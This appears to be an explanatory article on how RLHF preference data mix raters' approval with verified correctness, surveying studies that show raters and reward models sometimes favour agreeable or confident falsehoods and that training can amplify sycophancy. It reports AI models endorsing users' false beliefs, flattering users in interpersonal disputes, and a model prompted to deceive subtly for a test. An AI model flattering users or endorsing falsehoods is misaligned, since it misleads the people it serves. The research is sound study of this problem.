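# Separating what raters like from what they have confirmed as correct in AI preference data

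## What do raters record when they choose one answer over another?

Preference data record which of two or more answers a rater preferred. The makers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that adjusts a language model to produce the sort of answers people choose. Most raters are paid contractors, though some products also show ordinary users two answers and ask them to choose. The method works very well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 retrained with RLHF to that of the original 175-billion-parameter model.

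Raters record which answer they chose, but not why. They may have chosen it because it reads well, is kind, or fits what they already thought, or because they looked the matter up and found the answer correct. Often the missing reason hardly matters, because the pleasing answer is also the correct one, but sometimes the two differ.

Suppose a person with a cold asks which antibiotic will shorten it. Answer A sympathises warmly and recommends amoxicillin. Answer B correctly explains that antibiotics do not work on colds. *Preventing and Treating Common Cold*, a fact sheet from the CDC, the US public health agency, says that antibiotics have no effect on the viruses that cause colds and that their side effects can still do harm. *Herbal Medicine in Acute and Chronic Sinusitis; Still a Cinderella?*, a review of treatments, reports that in placebo-controlled trials, people who took antibiotics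 for a cold did no better than people on placebo, and adults who took them had about 2.6 times the risk of side effects.

### From a choice to a trained model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers type a message to an early Anthropic assistant, read two answers and pick the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from the chosen answer. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and recorded every other comparison as a win for one answer, all with equal weight. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, describes reducing preferences to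 a winner and a loser as still normal practice (*Lecture 8*).

Next, developers turn the choices into scores. They take a language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and fit it to the recorded choices. The result is a reward model. The usual recipe relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

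P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the reward scores of the two answers to the same question, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* derives the formula from a simpler idea: each answer has a positive strength, and the probability that it is preferred is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by exp(r(A)) gives P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

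The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so no particular score means that an answer is acceptable, let alone true.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, the computer minimises the average of −log P over all recorded pairs. Suppose 70 raters in 100 pick the amoxicillin answer. For that pair, the best fit sets P to 0.7, which puts r(A) above r(B) by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 70 raters in 100 pick answer A on a different question because they opened a textbook and found it correct, the difference is again about 0.85.

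Bai and colleagues tested whether differences in reward model scores matched how often crowdworkers preferred one answer to another. The match was very close for models trained only on the helpfulness data. This is a good result, but it only concerns what people choose. A reward model that predicted every rater's choice could still rank the amoxicillin answer first, because raters preferred it.

Finally, the language model trains against these scores. At this stage researchers call it the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, gives the quantity to maximise as

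J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

x is the user's prompt, y is the answer, and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward. π is the policy, and π_ref is the model it started from. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ, and β sets the weight of that difference. The penalty keeps the policy close to text like what the raters saw, where the scores are most reliable. It offers little protection against answer A. If the starting model sometimes produced both answers, the policy can shift from one to the other without moving far from that model.

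In mathematics, by contrast, a program can compare a solution with an answer key, so developers can build pairs in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong. Lambert describes preferences as useful when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. The cold question has a right answer, but no simple program can grade a free-form reply to it, so developers use preferences there too. In the comparison data of Ouyang and colleagues, 45.6% of prompts asked for generated text and 12.4% were open questions, and contractors ranked the answers to both.

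### Liked, confirmed, true

Three quantities get mixed up in preference data. Approval is how much a rater likes an answer, or simply that the rater chose it over another. Rater-confirmed correctness is a rater's judgment, after some check, that an answer is accurate. Ground truth is whether the answer is in fact correct, which an answer key, an expert label or a later outcome can establish. When a rater compares two answers to a question about colds, the chosen answer gets the approval, but there is confirmation only if the rater checked, say by opening a health agency's page. Neither the choice nor the check affects whether an answer is correct.

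Crossing approval with ground truth gives four cells, and possible answers to the cold question fill all of them:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | A friendly reply that antibiotics won't help, with advice on rest and honey for the cough | Answer A: a warm recommendation of amoxicillin |
| Disliked | Answer B, to a user who was hoping for a prescription | A curt reply that names an antibiotic and nothing else |

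Answer A is an agreeable falsehood: a false answer that pleases the rater, often because it endorses something the user already believes.

The label "A chosen over B" shows that the rater liked A more than B. It doesn't show whether either answer is correct, so A may be right and B wrong, or the reverse, or both may be right or both wrong. Lambert makes the related point in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown, and that every answer in a comparison can be incorrect.

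The label still carries some evidence about truth, because raters notice and punish errors when they can see them. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors found made-up information in 21% of the trained models' answers on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, against 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check such answers against the source text, but they can't tell from what is on the screen whether amoxicillin shortens a cold.

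Patients' ratings of clinicians are a real-life parallel. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) examined 47,695 rated video visits for upper respiratory infections and bronchitis, which they chose because antibiotics are never indicated for them. Patients gave five stars to 97.7% of visits that ended with an antibiotic and 92.4% of those that ended with no prescription. The data are observational, and Kambam and colleagues doubt that the difference is meaningful when nearly everyone gives five stars. Still, patients rated the worse treatment slightly higher. Ratings also stayed high without antibiotics, with five stars for 95.6% of visits that ended with some other prescription, most often for symptom relief. These clinicians had training in how to explain why an antibiotic wouldn't help,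 so the top left cell of the table is a realistic goal.

### Why raters often don't check

Raters left facts unchecked partly because nobody asked them to check. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that led nowhere, which they could have discovered by clicking. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors labelling their training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. They reversed the order for the final evaluations because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but the reward model had been trained on labels made under the earlier instructions.

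Checking also takes time, which costs money. About 80% of Bai and colleagues' data came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that pays by the task, so a worker who spends ten minutes reading about rhinoviruses earns less per hour. Cost is also why Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. When contractors labelled the same items, they agreed about 73% of the time.

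Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip tasks that called for expertise they didn't have. This is sensible, but it works only when raters notice what they don't know. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds has no reason to skip a question about it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among common errors in preference data, with fact-checking, expert labels and retrieved documents as remedies.

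It also matters who asked the question. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged answers to their own messages, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts. Lambert relays a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's version of the method, about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's claim when it should correct it, which Lambert counts among the biases that can pass from preference data into finished models. For example, a rater who asks "which antibiotic will shorten my cold?" probably believes that one will, and may prefer an answer that agrees.

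Even a conscientious rater may be answering a different question from the one the developers intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes it to mean emotionally supportive could pick answer A without holding any view on antibiotics. Some ratings don't reflect a settled opinion. One person in their data scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Their evidence concerns general ratings and judgements of harm, not factual accuracy, and they accept that raters often judge clear differences in quality validly.

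A reward model that learns from unchecked choices can come to reward polish as if it were accuracy. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two answers, both written by people, about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing. The other was confident and well written but contained several errors, such as putting the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The reward models strongly preferred the confident answer. This test measured the learned reward, not raters' judgments. The reward models had also learned only from text written by language models, so the result may overstate how readily they would favor confident errors in ordinary chatbot output.

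### A check can confirm a falsehood

A rating form could record approval and confirmation separately by also asking whether the answer is accurate. That would be an improvement, but raters can still be wrong about accuracy. ContagionLive (2025), a trade publication on infectious disease, reported on a review of 227 studies from 98 countries, which found that less than half of people understand that antibiotics don't work against viral illnesses like colds and flu. Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*, found that two in five adults in France did not know this about flu.

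If raters came from that public and checked answer A only against their own memory, a majority could sincerely mark it accurate. Neither survey had people judge a chatbot's answers, so the figures show how a false confirmation could arise but not how often it does. Hiring more raters wouldn't fix this, because averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, and this is a mistake that people share. The row for answer A would read "liked, confirmed, false." Separating confirmation from approval is therefore not enough, because the confirmation also has to match the ground truth.

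### When agreement is the right answer

If developers penalised all agreement, they would penalise some correct answers. Had the user written that antibiotics are useless against a cold, the correct reply would have been to agree. Raters' approval is also useful information, because a correct answer that is rude or unreadable does little for someone with a cold. Rewarding caution can cause problems too. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this is partly why their model hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it at high speed. A useful remedy has to lower the reward for endorsing false claims without changing the reward for endorsing true ones.

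Researchers have proposed several ways to separate what raters like from what they have confirmed as correct. The most direct is to ask raters to score accuracy separately from how much they like the answer overall. Hindsight feedback delays the rating until the rater has seen a real or simulated outcome of following the answer. Informed raters get evidence, expertise or an AI assistant's help before they judge. Golden questions are tasks with known answers mixed in among the ordinary ones. A company can use them to identify accurate raters, train the others, and check calibration, which is how well a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Proper scoring rules reward probability estimates so that raters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Peer prediction scores a report by how much it helps predict what other people or models report, and needs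 no answer key.

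## How often do raters prefer an agreeable falsehood?

Raters do not reliably prefer a correction to an answer that endorses a user's mistake. Researchers at Meta checked three large preference datasets and found that in two of them, raters chose the agreeable falsehood slightly more than half the time. Earlier evidence is harder to interpret because it did not separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong.

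### Agreement as a predictor of choice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first systematic study of whether preference data favour agreement. They drew 15,000 pairs of answers at random from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more empathetic and which agreed better with what the user believed. Finally, they looked for the weights on those features that best predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

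P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a weighted sum of named features replacing the difference in reward. On comparisons not used to fit it, the formula predicted the crowdworkers' choice 71.3% of the time. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model reached about 72% after training on the same data, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what a large reward model learns.

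The strongest single feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 56%, all else equal. The effects accumulate, so an answer that leads on two features of that strength has a chance of about 62%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers chose, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger predictor when Sharma and colleagues refitted the model with some of the data or features left out. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

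"Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences" covers a lot of good behaviour, such as giving a short answer to a user who asked for one or agreeing with a user's correct claim. The regression is decent evidence that agreement helps an answer win, but it can't show how often the winning answer agreed with something false.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues built a test in which the user is meant to be wrong every time. It uses 266 misconceptions, about half of them from TruthfulQA (a benchmark of questions that people tend to get wrong) and *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks wellness advice. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked those with a web search. The researchers concede that a few of the 266 statements may be true.

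They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability of being true that Anthropic's Claude 2 gave each one. The easiest level includes the claim that 5G caused the coronavirus, the second includes the claim that going out in cold weather with wet hair gives you a cold, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun looks yellow from space. The levels are unevenly spaced. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions a probability below 1%, so most of the levels rank claims that it rated as almost certainly false.

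In each case a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One answer corrects the user and explains why. The other is an agreeable falsehood. To produce it, the researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, had it write 4,096 versions, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not select the corrections this way, so the comparison favours the falsehood. The results are therefore better evidence of how raters respond to a very persuasive sycophant than of how they respond to everyday chatbot answers.

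To measure raters' accuracy, the researchers had five crowdworkers judge each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers also scored the answers with the reward model behind Claude 2. It usually preferred the explained corrections too, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the falsehood 45% of the time, or for about 15 of roughly 33 misconceptions. When the correction was only a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model preferred the falsehood 95% of the time. That result is partly reasonable, since a bare denial helps little, but it suggests that a true answer needs a good explanation to be preferred.

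The human result tests whether raters can recognise ground truth unaided more than whether they like agreement. The crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's message, so they had no stated belief of their own to defend, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. A worker who picked the falsehood may have found the argument convincing rather than enjoyed the agreement.

### Confident errors survive fact-checking

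In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had some raters look things up. They had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, then asked one group of crowdworkers to score each answer from 1 to 5 and another group to mark which kinds of error it contained. They told the second group to use Google or Wikipedia to check for factual errors.

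The first experiment measured how much each kind of error lowered the first group's scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, even though other crowdworkers had spotted those errors while working from the same text. The scores therefore reflected approval and, only weakly, correctness.

Hosking and colleagues also found that raters' approval of an answer affects the errors they mark. As an attention check, the experiment paired some prompts with answers to different prompts. This made the answers irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions asked for factual errors "regardless of what the request said", but the crowdworkers still marked them as less factual. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it. Marking errors also influenced overall scores. When the people marking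 errors gave an overall score too, their scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the error list.

The second experiment varied the tone. Hidden instructions told the models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way, and a baseline had no such instruction. Since tone might change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked a subset of the answers carefully themselves. Leaving out answers that refused the request, they got these rates of factual error:

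| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers marked an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers a little over half as often as the researchers did, and in assertive answers less than a tenth as often. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

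The rates in the researchers' column are not very reliable. The researchers checked about 300 answers across five writing styles (the other two varied how complex the language was), or about 60 per style, so a handful of answers could change a rate by several points. They also knew what they were testing, and they admit that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Even so, a few disputed cases couldn't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

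Lack of time is probably a large part of why people with access to Google missed so much. The job paid £0.60 per pair, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two answers and checking both answers for as many as ten kinds of error. Under those conditions, many ticks in the "no factual errors" box may reflect little more than an answer's confident tone, even though they formally count as confirmations.

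The experiment concerns confident falsehoods rather than agreeable ones, because none of these prompts had a user belief to flatter. The two often go together, though, since there is little reason to hedge when telling users they are right. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Hosking and colleagues couldn't determine whether confidence makes answers seem better or good answers seem more confident.

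### Sorting agreement by whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, labeled ordinary preference data for whether the user's claim was valid, which the earlier regression had not included. They used three collections. HH-RLHF is the published version of Anthropic's crowdworker data. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare answers, usually from two different models, and vote. Community Alignment contains choices among four answers by people in five countries, and its makers designed it to capture diverse values.

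Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview identified the user's claims in each conversation and labelled each one, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. It then rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. This produced 41,783 graded instances. The researchers did not train any models on these data, so the results describe only what people chose.

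The main measure is the margin between how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and how often it was the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The answers in the remaining pairs tied on agreeableness.

| Margin in favour of the more agreeable answer, in points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
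|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 56% for the strongest features in the 2023 regression on the same Anthropic data, which is reassuring given how different the methods are.

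The second row shows why validity matters so much. When a user's factual claim is correct, the more agreeable answer is usually also the more accurate one, and a rater who picks it is doing the job well. If raters cared only about truth and nine in ten users were right, the raters would choose the agreeable answer most of the time, and a regression that left out validity would show a strong preference for agreement. Separating out the invalid claims would reveal that these raters prefer accuracy, because they would choose the correction when the user was wrong and the margin on those claims would be strongly negative.

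On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters slightly favored disagreement in Community Alignment, slightly favored agreement in HH-RLHF and strongly favored agreement in Chatbot Arena, where the margin was larger than on valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That seems right up to a point, since raters often favored agreement where it was appropriate, and one of the three datasets shows hardly any overall preference for it.

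Another reason to be cautious about the +23.4 is that a gentle correction scores as more agreeable than a blunt one, so a rater who prefers tactful corrections adds to the margin without endorsing a falsehood. The researchers therefore also used a yes-or-no measure of whether an answer failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. On this measure the differences look small, with preferred answers wrongly agreeing more often than rejected ones by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

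However, these small numbers are averages over all the pairs, and in 80% to 87% of pairs both answers had the same verdict. Such a pair can't reveal a preference either way. The informative pairs are those in which one answer wrongly agreed and the other did not. The published percentages are enough to work out what people chose in those pairs, and to do the same for the opposite mistake, in which an answer wrongly disputes a claim that deserved support:

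| How often people chose the answer that made the mistake | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer wrongly agreed, the other did not | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| One answer wrongly pushed back, the other did not | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Raters who reliably noticed and disliked wrong agreement would choose it far less than half the time, but these raters chose it about half the time or slightly more. They did tend to reject answers that wrongly disagreed with them in all three datasets, most clearly in Chatbot Arena, because people usually notice when an assistant contradicts something they know to be true. They have no such cue when an answer endorses their mistake.

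So a gap near zero means that preference data provide almost no pressure, on average, toward correcting users, so they may still be harmful. The percentages show how often raters preferred the answer that wrongly agreed, but they don't isolate a preference for agreement, because the pairs weren't matched on anything else. That answer may have won because it was longer, clearer or from a better model.

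The yes-or-no measure covers more than false statements of fact, because it also counts silence about unsupported or distorted claims. The closest published match to the antibiotic example is a subset of Community Alignment with only American raters. These raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user had made an invalid factual claim, and by 3.4 points when the claim was valid. Truth-seeking raters would show the opposite pattern, and this is the dataset that otherwise looks best. But the result is based on only 375 pairs from about 125 choices, and it may again include a preference for tactful corrections, so I would treat it as a reason to collect more data.

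### What the grader's mistakes do to these figures

All of these figures depend on an automated grader, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked against human labels. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers for wrong agreement and discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 answers. It caught all 131 that the humans judged to be wrong agreement, but it also flagged 24 of the 168 they judged acceptable, or about 14%.

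A grader like this overstates how common wrong agreement is. It flagged 42.1% of answers in a large sample from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If its false alarm rate there were also 14%, the true figure would be about 32%, because 32% plus 14% of the other 68% is roughly 42%. Two other graders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 32.2% and 30.6% of the same answers.

If false alarms are equally common among preferred and rejected answers, they mostly cancel out when the two are compared, and the measured gap is about 86% of the true one. The measured gap of 2.3 points in HH-RLHF would then mean a true gap of about 2.7. Random mistakes would also pull the percentages for the informative pairs toward 50%, so raters' actual preferences could be stronger than they look. But the mistakes may not be random. If the grader tends to mistake warmth for endorsement, and raters like warm answers,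 then some of the gap comes from raters choosing answers that are kind and accurate.

The graders also often disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict on wrong agreement for 71% to 78% of answers, and they agreed on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or that the pair was tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. All three still found positive overall margins in every dataset. The re-grading covered only those overall margins, so the +23.4 and the −2.3 each depend on one grader's judgment of what counts as an invalid moral claim. A grader can also share a popular misconception with the raters and so count an agreeable falsehood as appropriate agreement.

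### Advice about the user's own conduct

Moral and interpersonal claims produced the largest margin in Chatbot Arena. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how people rate agreement in this area.

In the first study, 804 people read about a dispute from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that this poster was in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second study, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

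In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher, an estimated difference of 0.64 points on the seven-point scale in the first and 0.46 in the second. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects were clear but moderate, and people who used the other version of the chatbot generally weren't unhappy with it.

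The sycophantic answers also changed what people thought. Participants who had discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the comparison group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Asking users whether an answer was accurate may not fix preference data, because the answer may already have persuaded them. This is an inference from the shift in participants' views, since Cheng and colleagues didn't ask them to verify anything.

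These experiments measure approval, and there is no confirmed answer about who was at fault in an argument. In the first experiment, the forum's verdict is a reasonable substitute. In the second, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have deserved its support. Each participant also saw only one kind of answer. Raters usually see answers side by side, and comparing a supportive answer with a critical one might help them notice what the supportive one leaves out, or might make the critical one seem harsher.

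### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Anthropic's crowdworkers rated answers to their own messages, unlike those in the misconception test. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

Shapira and colleagues start from two reasons a rater might favour an answer that endorses a false claim. The rater may find the answer more supportive or tactful without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and think the answer is correct. They call the second reason self-agreement. Users who rate answers to their own prompts almost certainly share the misconception in those prompts, while other raters may or may not.

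Suppose, as an invented example, that people who hold a misconception choose the agreeable falsehood 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. Users who state the misconception and rate their own answers will then choose it 70% of the time. Independent raters will choose it 40% of the time if two in five people hold the misconception, as with antibiotics and flu in France, and 22.5% of the time if one in twenty does. Independent raters would therefore help most when the misconception is rare.

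Several of the findings above fit the conjecture. In the misconception test, independent raters did worse on the claims that Claude 2 found more plausible, as expected from self-agreement if people find the same claims plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded how open each user seemed to disagreement. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreeable answers was 21.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 when the user seemed open to it. For unverifiable claims, the margins were 17.2 and 5.3 points. Visitors there vote on replies to their own messages, so it makes sense that those who wanted agreement rewarded it more.

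Other evidence offers less support for the conjecture. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's quality about 9% higher whether they discussed their own conflicts or imagined being a stranger. If having a personal stake made people much fonder of agreement, those discussing their own conflicts should have shown a larger preference. This is a weak objection, because one experiment used a single fixed answer to a clear case of wrongdoing and the other used a long conversation about an ambiguous case.

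Comparing these datasets can't settle the matter, because they differ in their raters, topics, models, instructions and prompt writers. Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture either. They score answers with existing reward models and collect no new human ratings.

The missing test is fairly simple. Researchers would ask people to write questions on topics with known answers, and record beforehand what each writer believes. For each question, they would produce two answers of equal length and tone, one endorsing the belief and one correcting it, and have the writer and several independent raters choose between them. Comparing writers with independent raters who hold the same false belief would separate the effect of having written the question from the effect of being wrong. The test would also need to include true beliefs, because writers might reject mistaken corrections more reliably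 than independent raters do, and a company that switched to independent raters would lose that advantage.

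## How much does training on such ratings change a model?

Training on preferences can turn a slight lean towards agreement into a strong one, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after something like this happened. But researchers who followed three open model families through training found that the models were already highly sycophantic before preference training, which made little difference on average.

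### How a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically what happens when a policy trains against a biased reward. In the objective given earlier, β was the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They write that weight as 1/β, so from here on a larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure towards high scores. For one prompt, with π_base as the starting model, the policy that maximises the objective is

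π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(β · r(y)) over the starting model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result follows because the objective equals (1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · D_KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and its divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise.

So training takes the answers the model already gives and multiplies the probability of each by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Let A(y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. After training, the share of endorsements is the starting model's average of A(y) · exp(β · r(y)), divided by Z. Subtracting the share before training leaves

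change in endorsements = Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z

The model endorses more false claims after training exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when endorsements tend to have larger weights than corrections.

Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Raters who see one answer of each kind choose the endorsement 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap (the average reward of endorsements minus that of corrections) is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, to about 1.17. The model's endorsement rate therefore rises by 24 points, to 54%, even though raters' preference for endorsements was only five points above an even split.

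The table repeats the calculation for other ratings and values of β, always starting from 30%. The last three rows use the rates at which people chose the wrongly agreeing answer in Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The paired answers also differed in length and quality, so these rows illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict the effect of training on those datasets.

| How often raters choose the endorsement | Endorsements after training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
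|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 58% | 37% | 68% | 92% |

If raters instead chose the correction 55% of the time, the same mechanism would reduce endorsements, and training at β = 5 would cut them from 30% to 14%.

The effect also depends on the starting model. The ratings that took the first model from endorsing the claim 30% of the time to 54% would take a model that starts at 1% to just 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, has little agreement for training to amplify.

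### Which comparisons create the gap

As in the preference datasets, the informative comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the claim and the other corrects it, because only these create the reward gap. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that the endorsing answer wins, then average them. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive. If the formula fits only roughly, the conclusion still holds when the bias is large compared with the misfit.

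Counting wins can give a different result from averaging log-odds. Suppose 90% of endorsements of false claims are tactful and win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are crude and win 1%. Endorsements then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the crude ones have such low rewards that the average gap is about −0.09. Very light training would make this model endorse false claims a little less often. At β = 5, however, training would almost eliminate the crude endorsements and make the tactful ones much more common, raising the overall endorsement rate from 30% to about 75%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average gap can be negative even when raters usually choose endorsements, and that the direction of the change can reverse as β grows. The average gap is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of heavy training.

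This analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Real reward models learn from limited data, and training only approximates the best policy, so the percentages in the table are not estimates for any actual product.

### Do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from general-knowledge benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some, the user added a tentative guess to the question, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user objected to the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

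For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. The three reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had a higher average score. That share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user offered a guess.

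This measurement of the learned reward shows that these reward models would push a policy towards the user's mistake on a large minority of prompts, and towards the correction on most of the rest. The percentages don't include the size of the reward gaps, so they can't show which effect would be larger overall. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles. Answers written to support the user are probably more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may reflect higher rewards for encouragement.

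They then used best-of-N selection to check whether the gap predicts what a policy does under optimization pressure. In this method, a model writes N answers and the reward model keeps the highest-scoring one, which has a similar effect to training but involves none. If 30% of answers were endorsements and every endorsement outscored every correction, the highest-scoring of four answers would be an endorsement 76% of the time. If the ranking were reversed, this would drop to less than 1%.

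As N increased, agreement with the user rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. This is not very surprising, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. But a different language model wrote the answers used for sorting, which shows that the gap isn't a quirk of one model's phrasing. The policy was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it, but that comparison covers only one pair of models and can't separate the effect of the reward gap from everything else that changed in training.

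### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

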